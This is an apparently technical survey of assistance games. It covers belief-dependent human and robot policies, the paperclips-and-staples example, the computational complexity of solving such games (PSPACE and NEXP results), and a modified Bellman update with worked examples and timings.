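The observed action rules out every θ that δ maps to some other action. The remaining values keep their relative odds.

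The belief of 2/3 in the earlier kitchen example came from a human who sometimes picked at random. The coordinator's human never does, which limits the beliefs that can arise. The current belief is always the starting belief restricted to the values not yet ruled out. With two recipes there are three possibilities: certain of the sandwich, certain of soup, and undecided. With ten recipes there are at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. If the human makes random errors, this limit no longer holds, because her actions shift the odds without ruling anything out.

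### Policies that depend on the belief

Like any POMDP planner, the coordinator can act on its belief alone. It sees the world state, so that belief comes down to $s$ together with a distribution $b$ over Θ, and this is also the robot's belief. An optimal coordinator policy is then a function from $(s, b)$ to a pair $(\delta, a^R)$. Handing each player its half gives Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which holds that some optimal policy pair has the form

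$$\pi^H: S \times \Delta(\Theta) \times \Theta \to A^H, \qquad \pi^R: S \times \Delta(\Theta) \to A^R,$$

where $\Delta(\Theta)$ is the set of probability distributions over Θ. The robot can forget the history and keep only its belief. The human can forget it too, but she has to keep track of the robot's belief as well as her own θ. In a game with a fixed end, both policies also depend on how many steps remain.

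The corollary removes a difficulty that games with private information usually have, which Fisac and colleagues describe as an infinite hierarchy. The robot has a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about that belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. Here the hierarchy stops at the first level because the human can calculate the robot's belief exactly from the public history and the agreed policies. As Fisac and colleagues note, this requires two rational players who coordinated perfectly before the game began.

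### Four goals and two signals

The human's policy has to depend on the belief, even though she knows θ and sees the world. A small game shows what goes wrong if it doesn't.

A human wants a robot to fetch one of four objects, A, B, C or D, all equally likely. At each step she sends a 0 or a 1, without penalty, while the robot either waits or fetches an object. Fetching ends the game, with a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one. The world state doesn't change until then. The discount factor is 0.9. The players move simultaneously, so the robot can't use a signal until the next step.

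The optimal pair gives each object a two-digit code:

| Object | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The first signal narrows the possibilities to two objects, and the second narrows them to one. The robot fetches that object at the third step, for a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81. The next-best strategy uses a code of unequal lengths, in which the robot fetches A after one signal, B after two, and C or D after three. Its average discounted reward is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.729) / 4 = 0.792.

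A human who wants B sends 0 and then 1. Her θ and the world state are the same at both steps, but the robot's belief has narrowed from four objects to two. A deterministic human who looks only at the state and θ must therefore repeat her first digit at every step. That digit splits the objects into two groups, and her later signals can't split them further. The robot's best reply is to guess at the second step, when it will be right half the time, so together they earn 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

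In their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, for simplicity. They mistakenly cite the 2016 paper as having shown that some optimal human policy depends only on these. In Corollary 1 of that paper, the policy also depends on the robot's belief, and the four-object game shows that the belief cannot be left out.

Random signals, which their definition allows, don't close the gap. If the chance of sending a 1 depends only on the state and the object, then 0 followed by 1 is as likely as 1 followed by 0, so the order of the signals carries no information. A robot that always fetches after two such signals is right at most 62.5% of the time, for a value of at most 0.506. A robot with any other schedule earns at most 0.792, even with a human who tracks its belief.

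The mistake has little effect on the Minecraft results, because training an assistant to respond to a fixed human model doesn't require that model to be optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a model with memory of past play predicted real people's actions better than one given only the current state.

The shortcut is harmless if the world state includes a clock, the starting state is fixed and nothing happens by chance, because the time and θ then determine everything that has occurred under the agreed policies, including what the robot believes. The human in the four-object game could then send her first digit at the first step and her second at the next. The loss may also be small in Minecraft, because a half-built house shows much of what its builders have done.

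### Paperclips and staples

In the four-object game, the human could signal to the robot without losing any reward. Usually the same actions both inform the robot and get work done, so the coordinator has to trade off these two aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show how this trade-off changes the human's behaviour.

The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is no discounting.

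The robot acts last, so it has no reason to gather information. The reward is linear in θ, so only the average θ under the robot's belief matters. If that average is $m$, making 90 staples is worth $90(1-m)$, making 50 of each is worth $50$, and making 90 paperclips is worth $90m$. The robot should therefore make staples when $m$ is below 4/9, paperclips when $m$ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

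Suppose the human behaves like an expert working alone and takes the largest immediate reward. She makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that sees two staples knows that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. The team's total for θ below 1/2 is $92(1-\theta)$, and the other half mirrors it. The expected reward is

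$$2\int_0^{1/2} 92\,(1-\theta)\, d\theta = 2 \times 92 \times \tfrac{3}{8} = 69.$$

Now suppose θ is 0.49. The expert makes two staples, the robot follows with 90 more, and the total reward is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. Had she made one of each, the robot would have taken θ to be 1/2 and made 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. She would have given up 0.02 in her turn to gain 4.1 in the robot's.

Against this robot the human is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. The middle option is worth 51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent between it and the staples when

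$$92\,(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, she switches to paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds she makes one of each. The robot has no reason to change its replies, since the average θ is now about 0.22 when she makes two staples and still 1/2 when she makes one of each.

The improvement in expected reward is the area between the old reward curve and the new one. At θ = 1/2 the middle option gains 51 − 46 = 5, and the gain falls linearly to zero at each threshold. The area is therefore a triangle of height 5 and width 10/92, or 25/92, which raises the expected reward to 69 + 25/92, about 69.27. No other assignment of robot actions to human actions does as well, so this one is optimal.

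A fully informed robot would switch from staples to 50 of each at 4/9. The human switches slightly later because her signal lowers the value of what she makes herself. At her threshold, one of each is worth 10/92, or about 0.11, less to her than two staples.

Telling the robot more can also reduce the team's reward. To illustrate the robot's inference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who divides the range of θ into equal thirds, making two staples below 1/3, one of each item up to 2/3, and two paperclips beyond that. Her three actions are equally likely, so they are as informative on average as three signals can be. But the team earns only about 68.11, less than with the expert. When θ is 0.35, for example, this human asks for 50 of each, although 90 staples would be worth more. Fisac and colleagues point out more generally that the human's aim is the team's reward, and that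 she teaches the robot only as far as informing it serves that aim.

### Three possible preferences

With a continuous θ there are infinitely many decision rules. If θ can take only the values 0.1, 0.48 and 0.9, each equally likely, the coordinator has 3³ = 27 of them and can try every one. By the formula that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give for one-round games, there are 3³ × 3³ = 729 policy pairs. The coordinator avoids searching all of these because the robot's best reply depends only on which values of θ remain possible, and there are seven cases:

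| Values still possible | Average θ | Robot's best action | Expected reward from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 90 staples | 81 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 50 of each | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 90 paperclips | 81 |
| 0.1 or 0.48 | 0.29 | 90 staples | 63.9 |
| 0.48 or 0.9 | 0.69 | 90 paperclips | 62.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 |
| all three | 0.493 | 50 of each | 50 |

The coordinator scores a decision rule by adding the human's immediate reward to the entry for each group of values that share an action, weighted by probability.

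The expert rule assigns two staples to θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.48, and two paperclips to θ = 0.9. The robot can't tell the first two values apart, so it makes 90 staples for both. The totals are 82.8 at 0.1, 47.84 at 0.48 and 82.8 at 0.9, which average about 71.15.

The best rule changes only the entry for 0.48, assigning it one of each. This lowers the human's own reward from 1.04 to 1, a loss of 0.04. The robot now recognises the middle case and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, instead of 90 staples, which would be worth 46.8. The gain of 3.2 is eighty times the loss. The total at 0.48 rises to 51, and the average over the three values rises to 72.2.

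The human gives up so little because at θ = 0.48 she hardly cares which items she makes. At θ = 0.1 she would give up 0.8 to send the same signal. The robot works on a much larger scale, so even a modest improvement in its choice outweighs her loss.

A rule can beat the expert's even if it seems backwards. For example, if the human makes one of each when θ is 0.1 and two staples when θ is 0.48, a robot that knows the rule can still identify every value of θ, and the pair earns about 71.95, more than under the expert rule. Six of the 27 rules assign a different action to each value of θ, and five of those six beat the expert rule.

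Improving one player's policy at a time can get stuck here, as it did in the button example. Under the expert rule, the human never makes one of each, so a robot that assumes an expert can't tell what that action would mean, and any reply to it is a best response. If the robot replies with 90 staples, a human at 0.48 gets 47.8 from making one of each and 47.84 from making two staples, so she still makes two staples. Neither player can improve alone, and the value stays at 71.15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this in the continuous game because their expert makes one of each at exactly θ = 1/2, which has probability zero but gives the robot a sensible reply. The coordinator doesn't need this detail because it evaluates the better rule together with the robot's best reply to that rule.

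One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the supplies example works only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this game, it does. If both players had the same three options, an expert human would choose the best one for her θ and the robot could copy her. Each would then earn the most possible in its own turn, so the human would have no reason to do anything else.

Longer tasks don't allow this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated navigation task in which the human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time and the robot then continues alone with the same moves. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A human who takes into account how the robot learns also visits other rewarding places. Over 500 random reward functions built from three map features,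 the robot's policy fell short of the best possible by 11.3 on average after expert demonstrations and by 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3. The robot used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm and the instructive human followed an approximate rule, so the figures don't show how well an optimal pair would do, but they do show that a human can gain from instructive behaviour when both players have the same moves.

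## How hard the reduced problem is

With three possible preferences, the supplies game has only 27 decision rules. With ten preferences it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and with twenty about 3.5 billion. In general, the coordinator chooses among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

actions at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless describe the reduced problem as exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP. They base this on the small hidden state, and concede that the action space is much larger and that the problem "may still be very challenging". Complexity theory gives a way to check whether the saving is real.

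### Complexity classes

A complexity class groups yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input gets longer. We can turn planning into a yes-or-no problem by setting a threshold $K$ and asking whether any policy has a value of at least $K$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

| Class | Problems that a computer can solve |
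|---|---|
| P | in polynomial time |
| NP | in polynomial time, if it could guess a solution and only had to check it |
| PSPACE | in polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | in exponential time |
| NEXP | in exponential time, if it could guess a solution and only had to check it |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP. They have not proved that any two neighbouring classes in the table differ, but most expect that they do. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

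PSPACE is large because a computer can reuse memory. A search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities takes far too long, but a 100-bit counter is enough to keep track of it.

### Results for general planning problems

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in an MDP is P-complete for finite horizons and for infinite horizons with discounted or average costs. Hiding the state makes the finite-horizon problem PSPACE-complete, provided that the input lists every state and the horizon is at most polynomial in the input's size. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, state this result for horizons shorter than the number of states.

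Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving Dec-POMDPs with two or more players is NEXP-complete, again when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For longer horizons they proved only that it is NEXP-hard. Since NEXP strictly contains P, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and this conclusion doesn't depend on open questions about neighbouring classes.

Membership in NEXP is the easy half of the proof. A nondeterministic machine can guess a policy for each player and then calculate the policies' expected reward. Writing the policies down takes exponential space because each one needs an entry for every history of observations. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018) count the possible policies in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*. With three actions and two possible observations, a three-step policy has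 seven entries, so each player has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. A five-step policy has 31 entries, so each player has about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness with a tiling puzzle on a huge board. Each player receives a random location, one binary digit at a time, and must name the tile that belongs there. They are penalized if their locations are equal or adjacent and their answers don't fit together. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board. With a hundred digits per coordinate, the board has 2²⁰⁰ squares, so a short game can require an extremely long policy.

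This hardness holds even if the players' observations together reveal the full state. Assistance games have that property, because the human sees both $s$ and θ, so this property can't be what makes them easier. But in the tiling proof, each player receives a long private string during play, whereas in an assistance game the only private information is θ, a single item from a list given in full in the input. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found other special structures that lower the complexity to levels between NEXP and P, such as when the players' actions and observations don't affect each other's.

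### Does the reduction deliver the saving?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their POMDP with a "NEXP-hard bound" that they say Bernstein and colleagues obtained by reducing an assistance game to a Dec-POMDP. That reduction shows only that an assistance game is no harder to solve than a Dec-POMDP. The hardness result applies to Dec-POMDPs in general, and assistance games are a special case that may be much easier.

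The claim of an exponential decrease is correct for the hidden state, which need not include growing private histories. But the PSPACE result bounds memory in terms of the size of the whole POMDP, including its actions.

A game with 35 world states, three actions per player and ten reward parameters has 14,175 entries in its transition and reward tables. The coordinator POMDP has 350 hidden states and 177,147 actions, so its transition table has about 21.7 billion entries. With twenty parameters, the game's tables grow to 17,325 entries and the coordinator's transition table grows to about 5 × 10¹⁵.

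Memory that is polynomial in the size of such a POMDP is exponential in the size of the game. Every problem in NEXP can already be solved in exponential memory, so Theorem 1 and the PSPACE result do not by themselves prove that the reduction makes the game easier to solve.

### A proof that uses little memory

Proving the saving requires working from the game's own tables instead of writing out the POMDP. Ten parameters and three actions give 59,049 decision rules, but each rule is just a list of ten actions, one for each parameter.

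Suppose the starting state is known and the prior is $P_0(\theta)$. Let $C$ be the set of parameters not yet ruled out, and let $V_t(s, C)$ be the most the team can still earn with $t$ steps left, counting only the parameters in $C$ and weighting each by its prior probability. If $C_a$ is the part of $C$ that δ maps to action $a$, then

$$V_t(s, C) = \max_{\delta,\, a^R} \Big[ \sum_{\theta \in C} P_0(\theta)\, R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a^R)\, V_{t-1}(s', C_a) \Big],$$

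with $V_0 = 0$ and no value for an empty set.

A depth-first search can evaluate this with little memory:

1. At the current history, guess a decision rule and a robot action.
2. Add the immediate reward, weighted by its probability and discount, to a running total.
3. Visit each possible next history in turn and repeat, until the horizon.
4. After finishing a branch, erase the guesses made in it.
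5. At the end, answer yes if the total is at least $K$.

The search visits each history once, so no guess is used again after it is erased. At any moment it stores one path through the game, with at most one decision rule per step. For ten steps in the example above, those rules take 200 bits. The number of digits in the running total grows only polynomially with the horizon and the length of the input.

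A deterministic algorithm can replace the guesses by trying every pair $(\delta, a^R)$ in order and storing the best value found at each level. This takes a great deal of time but only polynomial memory, and a random starting state adds just one more sum. The finite-horizon assistance game is therefore in PSPACE whenever the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input. This makes it exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP if, as most theorists expect, PSPACE is smaller than NEXP.

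### A matching lower bound

There appears to be no published proof that assistance games are PSPACE-hard. The closest published result is Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' proof that even one-round games are NP-hard. However, a fairly short construction proves PSPACE-hardness.

It starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem about formulas such as "there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$ that makes all these clauses true". Each clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The corresponding assistance game works as follows:

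- θ is one of the clauses, each equally likely.
- The variables come up in order. The robot sets the "there is" variables, and a coin toss sets the "for every" variables. The world state shows only the current variable and its value.
- After each variable, the human either passes or makes a claim. A claim ends the game, with a reward of 1 if the value just set makes her clause true and 0 otherwise.

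There is no discounting. While the game continues, the human has passed on every turn, so the robot's choices can depend on the earlier values but not on which clause she has. The team is certain to earn 1 exactly when the robot has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins land, which is equivalent to the original formula being true.

For example, suppose the two clauses are "at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true" and "at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is false". If a coin sets $x_1$ and the robot then sets $x_2$ to the opposite value, both clauses hold and the game is worth 1. If the robot has to set $x_2$ first, one clause holds immediately and the other holds half the time, so the game is worth 0.75.

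The game's tables are only polynomially larger than the formula, so finite-horizon assistance games are PSPACE-complete, like ordinary POMDPs. This holds even when each player has only two actions.

Removing chance puts the problem in NP. If the starting state is fixed and nothing happens at random, a pair of deterministic policies produces one course of play for each θ. A list of those courses is short, and a computer can check in polynomial time that they are consistent and add up their rewards. The problem is still NP-hard, because the construction without coin tosses encodes the question of whether an ordinary logical formula can be true.

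### Games without a fixed end

General POMDPs are much harder over infinite horizons. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given threshold. Their result covers discounted total, undiscounted total and average reward.

The proof adapts a known problem about probabilistic automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read letters. No algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton accepts some string of letters with probability above a given threshold. A planner that chooses letters without seeing the machine's state faces the same problem. According to *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Madani and colleagues also covered "leaky" automata, which stop with a fixed probability at each step, and this has the same effect as discounting.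 For total and average reward, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that the threshold problem is undecidable even if the planner always receives the same observation.

With discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case how the value compares with the threshold, but an algorithm can compute the value to any desired accuracy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so the planner can ignore them.

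Assistance games avoid even the exact version of the problem. The automaton's hidden state keeps changing, which can produce endlessly many beliefs, but θ is fixed and the world state is visible. As the coordinator's belief is always the prior restricted to the parameters still possible, a game with a known start has at most

$$|S| \cdot (2^{|\Theta|} - 1)$$

combinations of world state and belief. With 35 world states and ten parameters, that is 35,805. The coordinator therefore faces a finite MDP, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the MDP's size and hence exponential in the game's. This holds for both discounted and average reward, but not for planning against a fixed human who makes random errors.

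### What makes a game hard

The same finite set of beliefs shows how each feature of the game contributes to the cost. For each belief, the coordinator only needs to consider decision rules for the parameters still possible. Adding these up over all beliefs gives $(|A^H|+1)^{|\Theta|} - 1$ combinations. With three human actions:

| Reward parameters | Decision rules | Possible beliefs | Combinations of belief and rule |
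|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 1,048,575 | about 1.1 trillion |

A planner that stores the value of every belief evaluates each combination once per world state, robot action and time step. With 35 world states, three robot actions and ten parameters, that is about 110 million evaluations per time step.

The number of reward parameters affects the difficulty most. Doubling it from ten to twenty multiplies the number of combinations by about a million, while doubling the human's actions from three to six multiplies it by about 270. If the number of parameters is fixed, as in a kitchen that always has two recipes, the amount of computation grows polynomially in everything else. Doubling the horizon doubles this planner's computation. The horizon matters much more for a planner with too little memory to store a value for each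 belief, because it must recompute values along every branch.

The reduced problem is also hard because the human cannot tell the robot θ before play begins. If they could, solving the game would mean solving one ordinary MDP for each value of θ.

If Θ is continuous, there are infinitely many decision rules, so the table no longer applies. A planner can replace the continuous range with a grid, but grids grow quickly. Three preference weights with ten levels each give a grid of 1,000 points, and with three human actions there are about 10⁴⁷⁷ decision rules.

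Structure in the reward can make most of those rules irrelevant. In the supplies game, once we fix the robot's replies, the value of each human action is a straight line in θ. Each action is therefore best on a single interval, and some optimal rule divides the range into at most three intervals. For ten ordered values of θ, only 273 of the 59,049 rules have this form. The argument relies on the human acting only once, because if she acts again, her future choices also depend on θ, and the lines can become curves with several bends.

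### Approximate solutions

Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't make POMDPs easier to solve in general. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) consider finite-horizon POMDPs with non-negative rewards. They prove that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always calculate the optimal value to within any fixed percentage. This is a worst-case result, and they stress that fast algorithms may still do well on many POMDPs. For Dec-POMDPs, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* cites earlier work showing that finding approximate solutions is also NEXP-hard.

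The proof for POMDPs does not carry over directly to assistance games. It starts from a logical formula and has the planner assign values to the variables, then repeat them while the process checks the clauses. The process keeps one variable and its assigned value in its hidden state. If the planner later contradicts that value, the process moves to a state that gives no further reward. Repeating the test many times makes the gap between plans with consistent answers and plans without them as large as the proof needs. An assistance game cannot use this penalty directly, because θ can change the reward but cannot send the world into a different state.

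A polynomial-time method also gives an approximation guarantee for assistance games with non-negative rewards. For each θ, it multiplies the reward the team would get if both players knew θ by the prior probability of θ. Both players then act as if the θ with the largest product were the true one. The optimal value is at most the sum of these products, and the largest product is at least $1/|\Theta|$ of the sum. With two recipes, the method therefore achieves at least half the optimal value. No polynomial-time method can guarantee this for POMDPs in general unless P equals PSPACE.

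The guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. The POMDP result does not settle whether some fixed percentage is achievable for all assistance games. Some percentages are not achievable under standard assumptions, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' hardness result for one-round games also covers approximation.

Another way to avoid the worst case is to assume that observations are informative. POMDPs have quasi-polynomial planning algorithms if different beliefs always lead to noticeably different observations, and Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, extend this result to several players who share enough information. This condition can fail in an assistance game, because the coordinator can choose a decision rule that gives the same action for every θ. The human's action then reveals nothing about θ, and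 such a rule may be optimal when the most useful action is the same whatever she wants.

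## The modified Bellman update

Most of the decision rules that the coordinator considers are unnecessary. Once we fix the robot's plan, a human who knows θ can pick the best action for her own θ, and no other rule does better. Malik and colleagues use this fact to remove the search over decision rules from the Bellman update, the step of value iteration that computes a plan's value from the values of later plans.

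### One maximum for each reward parameter

Take a robot plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$, which consists of an action now and a later plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the human might take. The human's Q-value for an action is the expected reward if she takes it now and the game continues under the plan:

$$Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H) = R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

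Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and θ. The form above also covers the supplies game, where the reward depends directly on the actions.

The coordinator wants the decision rule with the highest expected value under its belief $b$. It can find that rule one θ at a time:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s, \theta, \delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H).$$

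The two sides are equal because a decision rule is a list with one entry for each θ, and each entry affects only one term of the sum. With ten reward parameters and three human actions, the left side compares 59,049 rules, while the right side picks the largest of three numbers ten times. The same rule is best at every belief, so the planner can discard the others without knowing the robot's belief.

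This works only because the human knows θ. If she didn't, she would have to take the same action for every θ, and the best she could achieve would be $\max_{a^H} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H)$, which is usually lower. The robot doesn't know θ, so the planner still has to try the robot's actions one by one.

It also matters that the robot's replies are already fixed, as they are in Xie and colleagues' separate choice for a better-informed player. In the kitchen, a robot following a fixed plan gives the same reply to bread whatever the human means by it. The planner accounts for the robot's inference when it compares plans, because a plan whose replies don't suit the human's behaviour gets a low value.

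Value iteration works backwards, so the planner already has the later plans by the time it uses them. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a POMDP whose dynamics vary over time. The planner treats the human as part of the environment but recalculates her behaviour for each robot plan.

### The algorithm

The two backups differ only in how they treat the human's action. Here Γ is the set of later plans that the planner has kept:

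| | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| planner tries every | decision rule, robot action and choice of replies | robot action and choice of replies |
| entry of the alpha-vector for $(s, \theta)$ | $Q_\sigma(s, \theta, \delta(\theta))$ | $\max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H)$ |
| vectors generated | $\lvert A^H\rvert^{\lvert\Theta\rvert} \cdot \lvert A^R\rvert \cdot \lvert\Gamma\rvert^{\lvert A^H\rvert}$ | $\lvert A^R\rvert \cdot \lvert\Gamma\rvert^{\lvert A^H\rvert}$ |

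The rest of value iteration stays the same. At each step back from the end of the game, the planner forms the candidate robot plans, calculates the human's Q-values for each plan, world state and θ, stores the largest, and prunes as usual.

The modified update also gives the human's half of the optimal pair, because she should take the action with the largest Q-value.

These plans branch only on the human's action, which is enough in the kitchen because the two players' actions determine what is ready next. If chance also affects the world, the robot can respond to the new world state too, so its plan needs a branch for each combination of human action and new state. The interchange of maximum and sum is still valid, but there are more plans.

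### The supplies game with both backups

In the supplies game with three possible preferences, the robot moves last and has three final plans, one for each action. Their alpha-vectors are:

| Robot's final action | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.48 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 81 | 46.8 | 9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 9 | 43.2 | 81 |

Each of the three replies is best at some belief, so the planner keeps them all. One step earlier, on the human's turn, a robot plan assigns one of these replies to each of her three actions. That gives 3³ = 27 plans, since the robot's action on her turn has no effect. The standard backup combines each plan with each of the 27 decision rules and generates 729 alpha-vectors, while the modified backup generates 27.

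One of the 27 plans answers two staples with 90 staples, one of each with 50 of each, and two paperclips with 90 paperclips. The human's Q-values under this plan are:

| Human's action | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.48 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 82.8 | 47.84 | 9.2 |
| one of each | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 9.2 | 44.16 | 82.8 |

A decision rule picks one number from each column, and the standard backup stores all 27 resulting vectors. The modified backup stores only the vector with the largest number from each column, (82.8, 51, 82.8). This vector's value at a uniform belief is 72.2, the optimal value found earlier.

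Pruning then leaves only two of the 27 vectors. The other remaining vector, (82, 51.04, 82.8), belongs to the seemingly backwards rule described earlier. It is better only if the robot considers 0.48 more than twenty times as likely as 0.1. The standard backup generates 729 vectors and ends up with the same two.

With twenty possible preferences, the standard backup would generate about 94 billion vectors. The modified backup would still generate 27, each with twenty entries instead of three.

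### Why the result is optimal

Malik and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that value iteration with the modified update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game. In their proof, the human knows θ, so the planner can read her Q-values off the alpha-vectors, and the inner maximum guarantees that a backup never discards her best action. The best policy among those that remain is therefore optimal.

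Pruning robot plans needs a separate argument. Suppose the best plan at belief $b$ replies to some human action with a plan that the planner has already pruned. If the human's decision rule stays fixed, then after she takes that action, the robot's belief is $b$ restricted to the parameters for which her rule prescribes it. Pruning guarantees that some kept plan is worth at least as much at this new belief, so the planner can substitute it without lowering the team's expected reward. A different action may now be better for the human at some θ, in which case switching to it raises the reward further. The planner can replace every pruned reply in this way, so some plan that uses only kept replies is at least as good as the original.

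Theorem 2 states that the modified update reduces the time and memory for one step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The proof relies on both being proportional to the number of actions, which the modified update reduces from the coordinator POMDP's $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ to $|A^R|$. For memory, the factor is exactly the ratio between the numbers of vectors. The reduction in time is slightly smaller in a straightforward implementation, because each modified entry requires comparing $|A^H|$ numbers, while a standard entry requires looking up one. With ten parameters and three human actions, the factor for time would be closer to 3⁹ (about 20,000) than to 3¹⁰.

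### What the update doesn't save

The modified backup still generates $|A^R| \cdot |\Gamma|^{|A^H|}$ plans at each step, the same number as when the robot plans against a human with a known rule. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and without pruning the number of plans grows from 3 to 81 to about 1.6 million. With three ingredients, the number reaches the 4.4 trillion calculated earlier.

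Adding an ingredient raises the exponent, while adding a recipe directly affects only the length of each vector. More recipes can also increase computation indirectly, because more plans may be best at some belief and so remain after pruning. The game is still PSPACE-complete, so it would be very surprising if an update made every step fast in all games.

Malik and colleagues point out that planners can combine the modified update with methods for partly visible states. These methods save further work because the robot sees the world state and only needs a belief over θ.

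### Timings

Malik and colleagues compared the two updates on the kitchen task by measuring how long exact value iteration took to find the optimal robot policy on a machine with 16 GB of memory. They fixed the number of ingredients at two and varied the number of recipes, all of which the robot initially considered equally likely.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
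|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

The modified update was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,550 times faster with three. Theorem 2 predicts factors of only 9 and 27 for a single step. Malik and colleagues don't explain the difference, but pruning is a likely cause. To test whether a plan is best anywhere, a planner may have to compare it with all the others, so a list 27 times as long can take far more than 27 times as long to prune.

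Malik and colleagues also compared the methods with more ingredients. With three, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Five seconds is still far longer than any of the two-ingredient runs took. They report that both methods scaled much worse with ingredients than with recipes, as we would expect from the exponent $|A^H|$.

### Humans who don't always choose the best action

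The optimal policy pair assumes a human who never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues relax this by replacing the maximum with an average. Their general update needs only a rule $\pi_H$ that turns the human's Q-values into action probabilities:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_\sigma)\; Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H).$$

The most common such rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which the human picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H))$. With a large β she nearly always chooses the best action, and with a β close to zero she chooses almost at random. Her Q-values account for her later mistakes because the alpha-vectors for later steps include their effects.

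She still takes the robot's plan into account. An action that leads the robot to do the right thing has a high Q-value, so she is more likely to choose it and thereby teach the robot. Unlike her, the fixed human of an assistance POMDP behaves the same way when the robot's plan changes.

For any robot plan, the formula gives the correct expected reward. The vectors are still linear in the belief, because the human's probabilities depend on θ and the plan but not on $b$. The number of plans is the same as before.

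### Fisac and colleagues' recursion over beliefs

Fisac and colleagues had already solved assistance games with a Boltzmann-rational human, using a different method. They store a value $Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ for each belief instead of for each plan. At each backward step, with the robot moving first, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The human chooses $a^H$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta))$.
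2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using these probabilities.
3. On its next turn, the robot takes the action with the highest expected value under its new belief.
4. $Q$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from the new state and belief.

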